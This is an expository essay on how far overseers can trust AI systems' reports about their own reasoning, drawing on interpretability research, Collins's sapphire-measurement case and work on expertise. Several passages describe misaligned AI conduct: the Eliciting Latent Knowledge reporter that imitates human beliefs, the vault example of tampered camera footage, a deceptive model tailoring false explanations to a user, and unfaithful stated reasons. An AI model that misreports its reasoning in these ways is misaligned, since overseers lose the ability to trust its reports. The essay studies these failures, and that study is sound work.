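Someone who needs to know whether a hint changed a model's answer doesn't have to resolve most of this dispute. The model's report is faithful if it accurately describes what the hint did, whether or not the model represents its own states as such.

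The mechanism matters when the receiver relies on the report in new conditions. The rule about large activations would give false alarms if ordinary text made an activation large, and would miss any intervention that left it small. A high score on familiar cases would not reveal these errors. The receiver needs tests in which the state or its usual sign occurs without the other, as happened when the obsession was only in the prompt.

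It also matters whether the input alone would have given the same answer, a problem called text inversion in activation oracles. A report based only on the input is least helpful when two systems respond to the same text for different reasons, and an auditor looking for a hidden motive needs to discover that difference.

If an earlier version of a model can describe the newest one as well as the newest one describes itself, overseers who distrust the newest model could train the earlier version to explain it. Li and colleagues tried this only with small models, and in high-stakes situations they would check any such explanation with experiments on the model being explained.

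A study by Plunkett and colleagues tested models on questions closer to what an overseer might ask about a decision. Singh and colleagues call it the most carefully controlled positive result in this area. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between items such as condos or holidays on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the models saw example choices but never the weights. When asked how heavily they had weighed each attribute, the models gave figures that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights their choices implied. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for kinds of item that the further training had not covered. Before any of this training, the models did no better than chance at guessing the weights.

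The models may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences rather than observing a decision as they made it. Either kind of report would be enough for a buyer who wants to know why the system keeps recommending small flats. But if later training changed the preferences and not the stored fact, the reports could become false without sounding any different.

### How much is available to report

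Li and colleagues gave their explainers the activation to describe, but when a user simply asks a model about its work, the answer can draw only on information that reaches the parts of the network that produce words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated how much of the activity in Claude models reaches those parts.

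They used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says at that point or later. If h is the activation at the layer and h_final is the activation at the end of the network, the calculation is:

```
J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))
```

The derivative ∂h_final / ∂h is a table of how strongly each number in h affects each number in h_final. The researchers average it over a thousand passages so that J captures what an activation tends to make the model say in general. W is the model's own matrix that turns its last activation into a score for every word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are those the activation makes the model ready to use.

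Each word therefore has a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that combine a few of these directions, usually up to 25, the J-space. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby".

The lens finds directions that affect the model's words, so we would expect them to affect its reports. The more informative experiment compared these directions with the rest of the model's information about a concept. The researchers recorded the activation that each concept produced and split it into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside. When they replaced the inside part with another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59%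 of the time. When they replaced the outside part instead, scaled to the same strength, this happened 5% of the time, and never when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

A model can use information to do a task without using it to report on itself. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced the model's internal direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

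Another test used text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model correctly answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines, so the path that produced the answer was different from the one that controlled the line breaks. This is close to Turner's view that people who state what they tacitly know build the statement when someone asks for it.

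Removing the strongest contents of the J-space reduced the model's multi-step reasoning performance to near zero, but it still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks the model can still do "automatic", though they warn that these may not be the tasks one would expect. If a system's best skills are automatic in this sense, its unaided reports may be least informative about them. A trained explainer might do better, because it receives the activation directly. Li and colleagues used features from almost every layer that had not been selected for being easy to put into words.

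Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) estimates that the J-space can hold a few dozen concepts and accounts for under 10% of the model's internal activity. The percentage measures variance in the activations, not knowledge, and the lens probably misses some of what models can report, so it doesn't follow that models can report less than a tenth of what they know. But the swaps are evidence of a real division, whatever the exact figure. Anthropic adds that Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model.

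Models can get round the limit by writing down their steps, called a chain of thought. Removing the J-space contents hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working. Overseers value these steps partly because people can read them too.

### Concepts without a word

The Jacobian lens can only label concepts whose names are a single token. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as two separate words that the researcher has to put together. An unnamed concept may be spread over many words or match none.

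One response is neologism learning, which John Hewitt and colleagues described in 2025. They add an invented word to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. To teach a word for "short", for instance, they use requests for short answers in which the new word replaces "short", each followed by a brief reply. Afterwards, a user can put the word in a request to get that kind of answer.

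People can use the invented word to control the concept without learning what the concept is, so the researchers also asked the model to define the word. They had not trained the model on a definition, so its answer had to come from what it already associated with the new numbers. To test the definition, they gave it to the model as an instruction in place of the word. If "brief and direct" is an accurate definition, asking for brief and direct answers should have much the same effect as using the word.

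This is a good test of whether the definition captures what the word does, and no one has to judge whether the definition sounds right. But the definition is given to a model, as with natural language autoencoders, and a definition that works for a model may not work for a person. For example, the model offered "lack" as one synonym of a word for short answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" did shorten its replies, although an English speaker would not understand the phrase that way. The researchers call such expressions machine-only synonyms.

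A person would need a further test, such as using the definition to sort new answers into those that show the concept and those that don't. People can already do this for concepts like flattery or answer length, so these concepts are suitable for checking the method, but people would learn little from the definitions. For a concept like the one behind AlphaZero's bishop move to g5, researchers would first have to find examples. Schut and colleagues could find them without understanding the concept, so the two methods might work together. A chess player who learned the new word would still have to connect it with positions.

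### Explanations that develop in conversation

Also in 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed agentic interpretability, in which a model adapts its explanation to one person, unlike a definition or feature label, which is the same for every reader. Over a conversation, the model infers what the user knows and misunderstands and uses this to choose what to explain next, while the user comes to understand the model better. They compare such a model to a teacher whose success depends on what the student comes to understand.

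This is closer than any of the trained reports to the idea that a report has to fit its receiver. A club player puzzled by AlphaZero's bishop move could say so, and the model could pick a comparison that clears up the confusion. The user would not have to know which question to ask. But the model would have to judge the user correctly, and in Besch and Gerstenberg's study even the better models sometimes misjudged which alternative a questioner had in mind.

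Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up some completeness in exchange for interaction. A conversation covers only what the user and model happen to discuss, so it may miss things that a systematic inspection of the model's internals might find. The method also depends on the model's cooperation, so they consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model might be deceptive. A deceptive model could use a detailed picture of the user to work out which false explanation that person would accept.

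The method is also hard to evaluate because the user's replies shape the explanation. If one person learns a lot and another learns little, the cause could be the model's teaching, the questions each person asked or what each already knew. Researchers can't find out by giving both people the same explanation, because the method they want to test adapts the explanation to each person.

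## Trusting a skill one does not have: the sapphire measurements

People who work with an expert can become convinced that the expert is right before they have learned to do what the expert does. In 1998, for example, physicists at Glasgow University came to believe a Russian measurement that they had not seen the Russians make and that nobody in the West had managed to repeat. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied the case through interviews and by watching experiments in Glasgow. An overseer deciding whether to believe an AI system about a skill no human has is in a similar position, but has less evidence.

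### A value that only Moscow could reach

The quality factor, or Q, of a material indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. For an object that vibrates f times a second, the time it takes to lose half its amplitude is:

```
half-time = Q · ln 2 / (π · f)
```

For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky claimed to have measured Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ in sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷. The small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a crystal with the highest Russian Q would take about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude, while one with the best Western Q would take less than five. The measurements mattered because physicists were choosing mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, and mirrors with a higher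 Q add less noise.

To measure Q, physicists hang a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire, clamp the ends of the loop above it, and pump the air out of the chamber. They set the crystal ringing with an electric field, switch the field off, and use a laser to track how fast the vibration fades. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, and every leak lowers the reading. Hardly anything can make the crystal ring longer than it should, although a dishonest team could easily fake a longer ring by putting a false time scale on the chart. A low reading was therefore weak evidence against the Russians, because an unskilled experimenter would get one even if their claim was true.

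Western physicists had other reasons for doubt. They could not be sure that the Russians' crystals were ordinary, since some of the early work was for cruise-missile guidance, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up. One scientist said the Russian experiments involved a lot of "black magic". Braginsky was well known for his theoretical work, but a prominent American experimenter had publicly disputed one of his group's earlier results.

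In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards, a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit, but after a few days in Moscow the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were correct.

Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he said had a high Q. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions and measured a Q no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence almost as disproof, but the leader of the Glasgow team, whom Collins calls Donald, still did not doubt Checkhov.

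Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. In mid-June, after a week's work, the group measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so the Russians had not needed special crystals. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which is the best evidence that the skill had passed to Glasgow. These results confirmed that sapphire can have a very high Q, but did not confirm the full 4 × 10⁸.

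### What the visits added

The Glasgow physicists were experienced. They could already hang a crystal, run the vacuum chamber and read a Q from the decay, but they could not reduce the losses enough. They also had a book by Braginsky and two colleagues that described the method.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on in person but have not passed on, or cannot pass on, in writing. The five include concealed knowledge, which experts keep to themselves or journals have no room for. Ostensive knowledge can be conveyed by pointing, demonstrating or letting another person feel a thing, but not through words or pictures. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters without anyone realising it, such as using a short electrical lead in the British lasers. Uncognised knowledge lets people speak their native language without knowing how they do it, and Collins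 leaves open whether science will ever explain it. He thinks no uncognised knowledge had to pass from Moscow to Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of physics.

The remaining kind, mismatched salience, may be the most important for reports by AI systems. A difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and two people may pay attention to different ones. The expert then does not realise what the other person needs to be told, and the other person does not know what to ask. Neither is hiding anything, and the missing fact may be easy to put into words once somebody thinks of it.

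The length of the suspension is a good example. The Glasgow group used threads about as long as those planned for the full-size detectors, which seemed a natural choice. Checkhov used the shortest he could. If the thread and the crystal vibrate at similar frequencies, energy drains from the crystal, and a short thread has fewer frequencies at which this can happen. The Russians' book showed a very short thread in a diagram, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic and ignore its proportions.

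The vacuum is a similar case. The Glasgow group pumped out air for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved this time by accepting a pressure ten to a hundred times higher. Most of what he needed to learn did not depend on the best vacuum, so he used it only for the final measurement. This let him try many more set-ups, but a published report would be unlikely to mention the pressure in trial runs.

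Other details were harder to convey in writing. According to the book, a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but there are no words for the right amount. Too much makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. In one method, Checkhov greased a thick thread with lard, wiped it, hung the crystal from it to leave a faint track, and then hung the crystal from a fine silk thread resting in the track. In another, he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists found that this worked only with certain people's skin, and their notebook records switching from "George-grease back to Fred-grease". One of them learned to judge by eye whether a band of grease was enough, but could describe the skill only as a feel for it.

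Asking for a longer explanation does little to fix mismatched salience, since an expert will probably expand on what already seemed important to them. In Glasgow, the two sides solved the problem by watching each other work. Checkhov could see what the others were doing wrong, and they could see him do things they would not have thought to ask about. An AI system might correct an overseer's attempt in the same way, but only if the overseer can attempt the task.

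### Reporting how hard a skill is

Donald said that the main thing the group had learned was patience. If several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they used to accept it as the crystal's true value. Checkhov would continue for days, changing small things, before he believed such a result. To persist like this, a person has to know that the experiment is hard, even after the first success. Collins compares it to learning to ride a bicycle. People who thought it took one minute would fall off for a few minutes, conclude that nobody can ride, and give up.

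He therefore proposes that scientific papers include a small addition, a "second order measure of skill", stating how hard a result was to get and how hard it still is. In his invented example, a team reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, each lasting about a day. Measurements on new samples now take around seven two-hour runs, with a range of 1 to 13. The team also shows how many runs each of its last ten samples needed.

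Readers can understand these figures without having the skill, so they could be useful in reports by AI systems too. A system could state how many attempts it made and how many failed, and readers could check this against its logs. But the figures would not show which variable to change. They also reflect the reporter's own difficulty, and a less prepared reader might need many more attempts. If a claim is false, reading "it took us 165 runs" gives people a reason to keep trying for a long time. Collins's main worry is that scientists would see such admissions as weakness, because the conventions of their writing make the work look effortless.

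### Why Glasgow believed Checkhov

When Collins pressed him to explain his confidence, Donald first described what had happened at the apparatus. Checkhov would ask to modify something slightly, and the results would improve. He would say that a certain change would make things worse, and when the group made it, things got worse. Donald also said that they hardly needed words because they thought the same way, and that Checkhov preferred a quick sandwich in the laboratory to going out for a meal. Collins adds another reason for confidence, the care and integrity that the visitors had seen in Moscow.

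The predictions are the best of these grounds, because Glasgow could have proved them wrong with its own instruments. Someone who did not understand the losses could hardly have kept guessing correctly which small adjustments would help. But the predictions concerned only low and moderate Qs, the only ones the group had seen. A person could be excellent at reducing losses and still be mistaken about how high sapphire's Q can go. It was reasonable to trust the high measurement because of this skill only because errors in this experiment nearly always lower the reading, so an experimenter who was good at removing losses was unlikely to have reported a value that was too high.

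The feeling of thinking alike is much weaker evidence, because two people can share a mistake and a charming fraud can produce the same feeling. Hard work is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can work hard on something false. Neither would be good evidence about an AI system, because a language model can easily sound as if it thinks like the user, and working all night shows nothing about its honesty.

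Because the group trusted Checkhov, they also accepted his explanation that a disappointing result came from a poor piece of sapphire. Accepting it turned out well, but a team with a false result could have given the same explanation. It could be tested only when he brought another piece.

Donald's account may also be simpler than what happened. He seems to have given it after the success of June 1999. He mentioned 90 hours of work in a week, but that was during that summer's visit, so it cannot explain what he believed in January. The group was also convinced in Moscow, before Checkhov had predicted anything in Glasgow. The predictions may have strengthened a belief that began with a general impression that the Russians were careful and honest.

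### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to do this, by assessing the issue itself or the reliability of the people who testify about it. Goldman chooses the second because the novice lacks the training to settle the issue. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

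An argument can directly justify a novice's belief if the novice can see that its premises are true and support its conclusion. Usually the novice cannot tell whether the premises are true, and Goldman calls such premises esoteric. The novice may still use the arguments indirectly, by noticing that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply and inferring that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters give them too. When no human has the skill, people can use arguments only in this indirect way, and smoothness is even weaker evidence from a language model, which can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection.

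Agreement counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Let X and Y stand for two experts' acceptance of a claim H. The weight of their joint support is a product of two ratios:

```
P(X | H) / P(X | not H)  ×  P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)
```

Suppose two experts, X and Y, each accept true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. If X supports a claim, the odds that it is true become four times higher, and if Y independently supports it too, they become 16 times higher. But if Y simply repeats what X believes, Y's support doesn't change the odds any further, however reliable X is. The same is true if Y follows X only some of the time but does so equally often whether the claim is true or false. If no human has the skill, the only other experts are AI systems. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may make the same errors, so their agreement could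 count for little more than one opinion.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered what those experts accept. For a skill no human has, no such experts exist. A system whose skill had been shown in some other way could assess other systems, but its judgment might not be independent of theirs.

Evidence about interests is more useful here, since an outsider can often find out who gains from a claim. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Overseers can similarly ask what an AI system's training rewarded. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, in which only the result counted, so it had no incentive to make its moves look sensible to people, whereas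 a system trained on users' approval might have one. Overseers can learn from this where to be suspicious, but not whether a given report is false.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can use them because a statement that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check. In 2001, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly makes such statements and they turn out to be true, a novice can infer that the person has special knowledge without having to learn it. Likewise, a car owner can see that a mechanic's repair worked.

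This kind of evidence is still available for AI systems wherever people can see the result. But while a record of doing a task well is a reason to trust the performance, it doesn't show that an explanation of the performance is accurate. AlphaZero's wins show that it plays chess superbly, and it would have won just as often if every move had come with a false explanation. To trust a system's reports about its skill, people need a record of whether such reports have been accurate. Checkhov had the start of such a record, since he said which changes would help or harm, and the group could see within hours whether he was right.

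The Glasgow case differs somewhat from Goldman's problem, in which a novice must choose between two experts. The Glasgow physicists were weighing one expert's claim against their own failures, and they knew enough to judge some of what he did. Goldman contrasts the novice with scientists who appraise a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own. The physicists were somewhere between the novice and these scientists, and closer to the scientists than an overseer of a superhuman system would be.

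### Domains without an outside test

A track record is useful only if outsiders can recognise success. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen considers fields in which they cannot. Nguyen calls a field subtle if it has no test of expertise whose results non-experts can understand, and isolated if it is not linked to another field that does have one. A cognitive island is a field that is both subtle and isolated. Axe-throwing is not subtle, since anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Particle physics may be subtle, but it is not isolated, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that their reactors work. Nguyen's most likely examples of cognitive islands are morality and aesthetics.

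Nguyen argues that advice can be useful on an island because most people who want it already have some ability. This is a reply to the pessimistic view that advice is useless there because the only people who need it cannot tell good advisers from bad. In one example, a friend keeps pointing out details in artworks. The other person had missed them but can see that they matter once they are mentioned. That is a good reason to think the friend sees more, even though no outside test exists. Experienced chess players might come to trust a stronger player's comments in the same way.

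But this method depends on the user's judgment. People with poor judgment will be impressed by bad advisers, whose advice will then make their judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and argues that even careful and honest people can fall into it. Knowing about the problem isn't enough to escape it, because people have only their faulty judgment to check with.

Anyone who can read a chart can see whether a vibration lasts for five minutes or 40, provided the chart is accurate, so measuring the Q of sapphire is not a cognitive island. Chess and Go aren't islands either, since anybody can see who won. The danger is greater for skills such as giving moral advice or judging which research questions are worthwhile. If an AI system became better than people at these, overseers might trust whichever system agreed with them or gave explanations they found moving, which would create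 an echo chamber. Training the system on those overseers' approval would make the echo chamber worse.

In 2002, Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. After long contact with plumbers, a sociologist may be able to ask good questions and answer others as a plumber would, but still be unable to install central heating. Managers of large scientific projects and reviewers from neighbouring fields often rely on interactional expertise. An overseer who had it would know better what to ask, and so might suffer less from mismatched salience.

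But people acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners, and cannot get it from books alone. If only an AI system has the skill, the overseer has to learn the language from the system being examined. No other practitioners could correct mistakes, and a fluent overseer might only have learned to talk as the system does.

### The cost of demanding reasons

Overseers could instead insist that a system justify everything it does in terms they already understand. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that such demands make people less honest. For example, head teachers who know a report will be public may write something bland and uninformative. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops her argument into a more pessimistic one. Non-experts often cannot understand experts' real reasons, so experts who have to justify themselves publicly may invent reasons that the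 public will accept, as O'Neill feared. They may also stop doing things they cannot justify to the public, which weakens their expertise.

Nguyen's main interest is in public measures of performance. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, long relied on how little each charity spent on administration. People who know the field consider this a bad measure, though it looks sensible to donors. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff and running costs until they could no longer work effectively.

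Both effects could occur in AI systems. Suppose a chess program moved its bishop to g5, as AlphaZero did, and had to give a reason that a club player would accept. It might say that the move develops a piece, which is true but doesn't explain why the move is better than the natural one. Or its training might teach it to prefer moves that are easy to justify, and it would then probably choose the natural move and play worse. Neither outcome requires intent to deceive, since models can learn to say what evaluators accept.

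Nguyen largely grants the best reply, that people demand transparency because they have grounds for distrust. Without it, experts are free to use their skill, but also to be selfish, biased and careless. Nguyen thinks such scrutiny is most justified when the experts are likely to be corrupt or biased and their overseers are careful and well-intentioned. When the stakes are high enough, scrutiny may be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Overseers have good reason to distrust an AI system whose motives nobody can vouch for. A hospital might sensibly choose a slightly less effective treatment plan that its doctors can understand over a better one they have to take on faith, but there is little reason to accept weaker moves in a chess game just because they are easier to understand.

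Nguyen also expects less harm when experts explain themselves to other experts, but this doesn't help when there are no other experts. Overseers could reduce the harm by asking for predictions they can check as well as, or instead of, reasons they can understand. Checkhov didn't need to explain why silk should pass behind someone's ear, because the group could measure the Q with and without the grease. Such a check shows whether advice works but not why the adviser gave it, which overseers also need to know if they suspect a hidden motive.

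## Tests of a report that need no skilled human

The Glasgow physicists could check Checkhov's advice because their own instruments measured the Q. An overseer of an AI system may see only what the system shows, and a system trained to satisfy that overseer could learn to report whatever the overseer finds convincing. A test that needs no skilled human is of little use unless it can detect when this has happened.

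### A reporter that learns what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) describes the failure with an imaginary vault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People rate predicted footage, and the system looks for plans whose footage they would rate highly. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show a false picture, can get as good a rating as one that stops a thief.

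The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage. Christiano and colleagues call such facts latent knowledge. They imagine extracting this knowledge by training a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label only the cases they understand, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in the cases that fool them.

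Two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and answers from that. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is it there? | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
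| The thief visibly covers the camera and takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond while the camera shows a perfect fake image | No | Yes | Yes, if anyone labels it |

Both reporters get a perfect score on the first two kinds of case, so training on those labels doesn't favour the honest one. If a case of the third kind gets into the training data, the person labels it wrongly and training favours the simulator. The reporter is in much the same position as Wittgenstein's pupil, whose examples fitted two ways of continuing, except that here one way is to copy the teacher's mistakes.

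*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the AI's model tracks what is at every point in space, for example, a reporter that translates it into human terms has to work out which patterns count as a diamond. With a large enough model, translating could be more complex than imitating a person's answers, so a training method that favours simple reporters might still produce one that imitates a person.

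Christiano and colleagues also considered having one person invent tricks that fool other people and label those tricks correctly. A reporter could pass this test by simulating a more careful person, but it would still miss tricks that no human could understand. These are thought experiments, and the researchers reject any method that fails in even one case they can coherently describe. So their argument shows that human labels cannot guarantee honest reports, but not that real models usually learn to simulate people.

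Fitting a report to its receiver increases the danger that a system will say what the person will accept rather than what is true. To choose a good foil or leave out what a person already knows, the system has to predict what that person believes and will accept, which a human simulator does well. A translator can also have a true answer that is hard to express in the receiver's terms, whereas a simulator always has something familiar to say. If training rewards reports that people find clear and convincing, it rewards systems for dishonestly changing a report's content as well as for honestly adjusting its form. To separate the two, researchers have to score the content against something other than the receiver's reaction.

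In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) scored a model's reports against experiments. They sampled 30 responses from a language model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. Another AI model picked out unexpected behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt and sampling again. For example, one prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a small function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, giving the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

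The researchers then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The labels came from measured results, so a model could not do well just by saying what a person would expect. The trained models improved on new prompts, including some from a different source, and on questions about the kind of hints Li and colleagues used.

However, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well when given only the same transcripts. A different model trained on the same data also predicted each model as well as that model predicted itself. The training may therefore have taught the models to guess causes from the text, as an outside observer would, instead of translating their internal states. The method also works only where someone can run the experiment and recognise the result, which nobody could do for the perfect fake image.

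### How much a report helps prediction

A receiver who can predict what a system will do may owe this to the system's report or may have known it already. Simulatability is therefore most informative as a gain:

```
gain = accuracy with the report − accuracy without it
```

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the receiver sees a case and the report, and predicts the system's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the receiver also sees the system's answer, and predicts its answer to a changed version of the case.

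Forward simulation has a problem called leakage. If a report begins "I rejected this application because", the receiver can tell the answer without learning anything about how the system decides. In 2020, Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction. They have a predictor guess the answer from the report alone, and count the report as leaking if the guess is right. They calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking reports, and average the two gains with equal weight.

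Suppose a system accepts or rejects 100 loan applications and writes a report on each. These numbers are invented:

| Reports | Correct without the report | Correct with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that leak | 48 (60%) | 72 (90%) | 30 points |
| 20 that do not leak | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 0 points |
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 84 (84%) | 24 points |

The uncorrected gain is 24 points. The corrected gain is (30 + 0)/2, or 15 points, which still overstates the benefit because the reports did not help at all when they didn't give away the answer. The separate gains of 30 and 0 are more informative than their average. Sorting the reports by whether they give away the answer is also imperfect, since a predictor choosing between two answers will often be right by luck.

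Counterfactual simulation avoids most of this problem. The receiver knows the original answer with or without a report, and has to predict the answer in a different case. A report that only repeats the original answer therefore adds nothing, but learning that the applicant's income was too low helps the receiver predict what happens to a similar applicant who earns more.

The result also depends on how much the receiver could have worked out from the case alone. In another study that Singh and colleagues re-examined, models had to predict how strongly their own activations favoured a remembered fact over a false statement in the prompt. Llama 3-70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time, but a simple classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did so 50% of the time.

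### Do models' explanations help others predict them?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that they do, at least for simple decisions. Their 18 models answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and explained each answer. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar question, usually about a real person who differed from the first in at most two ways. Mayne and colleagues also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

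```
normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the report)
```

In the loan example, the uncorrected gain would be 0.24/0.4, or 60% of what was possible. Across the 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of what was possible. The best explanations therefore corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. They helped most on diabetes (43%) and least on moral dilemmas (6%).

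Some explanations misled the predictors. For the ten models with published figures, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It went straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

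The gains fall short of 100% both because some explanations are false and because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. But nearly all of the benefit remained, so most of it seems to come from having any sensible explanation of the answer, and only a little from the explanation being the model's own.

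Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result with the odd behaviour they had found. Ordinary explanations by the two models they studied helped none of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. They then trained the models to give open-ended explanations like those the investigating model had written. These explanations helped the weaker predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled the stronger ones. The stronger predictors already did well from the transcript, which left less room for an explanation to improve their predictions and more room for it to worsen them.

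Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles brought no improvement either, nor did sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into features with a short description of each. The tools' output usually mentioned both the aspect of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour. But the natural language autoencoders' texts explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the claims for which the edit had changed the behaviour.

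These results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues. A decision about a patient with a few listed features may follow a rule that fits into a sentence, while a strange answer to a long prompt can have causes that neither the model nor its reader would mention.

Both studies used AI predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the next question. When it didn't, a persuasive detail could mislead them. For example, an explanation that compared mail carriers with people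 in more dangerous jobs led one person to wrongly predict GPT-4's answer to a question about police officers.

A high gain shows that a report helps a particular receiver predict how the system behaves in cases like those tested. The receiver does not need the skill, but must be able to apply the criterion in the report. "The queen belongs on d2 because it restrains the knight" helps to predict AlphaZero's other moves only if the receiver can see when a knight needs restraining. The test does not directly measure how the system reaches its answers. It can also miss the failure in the vault example, because if people understand every test case, a human simulator's reports will predict the system's behaviour as well as a translator's.

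### Altering the stated factor

An overseer can also change the factor that a report mentions and run the system again. This test doesn't require a receiver to make a prediction, and it can expose a false reason that everyone finds plausible. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only four times. Popularity may have played some part, but list position mattered far more, and the model didn't mention it in its reasoning.

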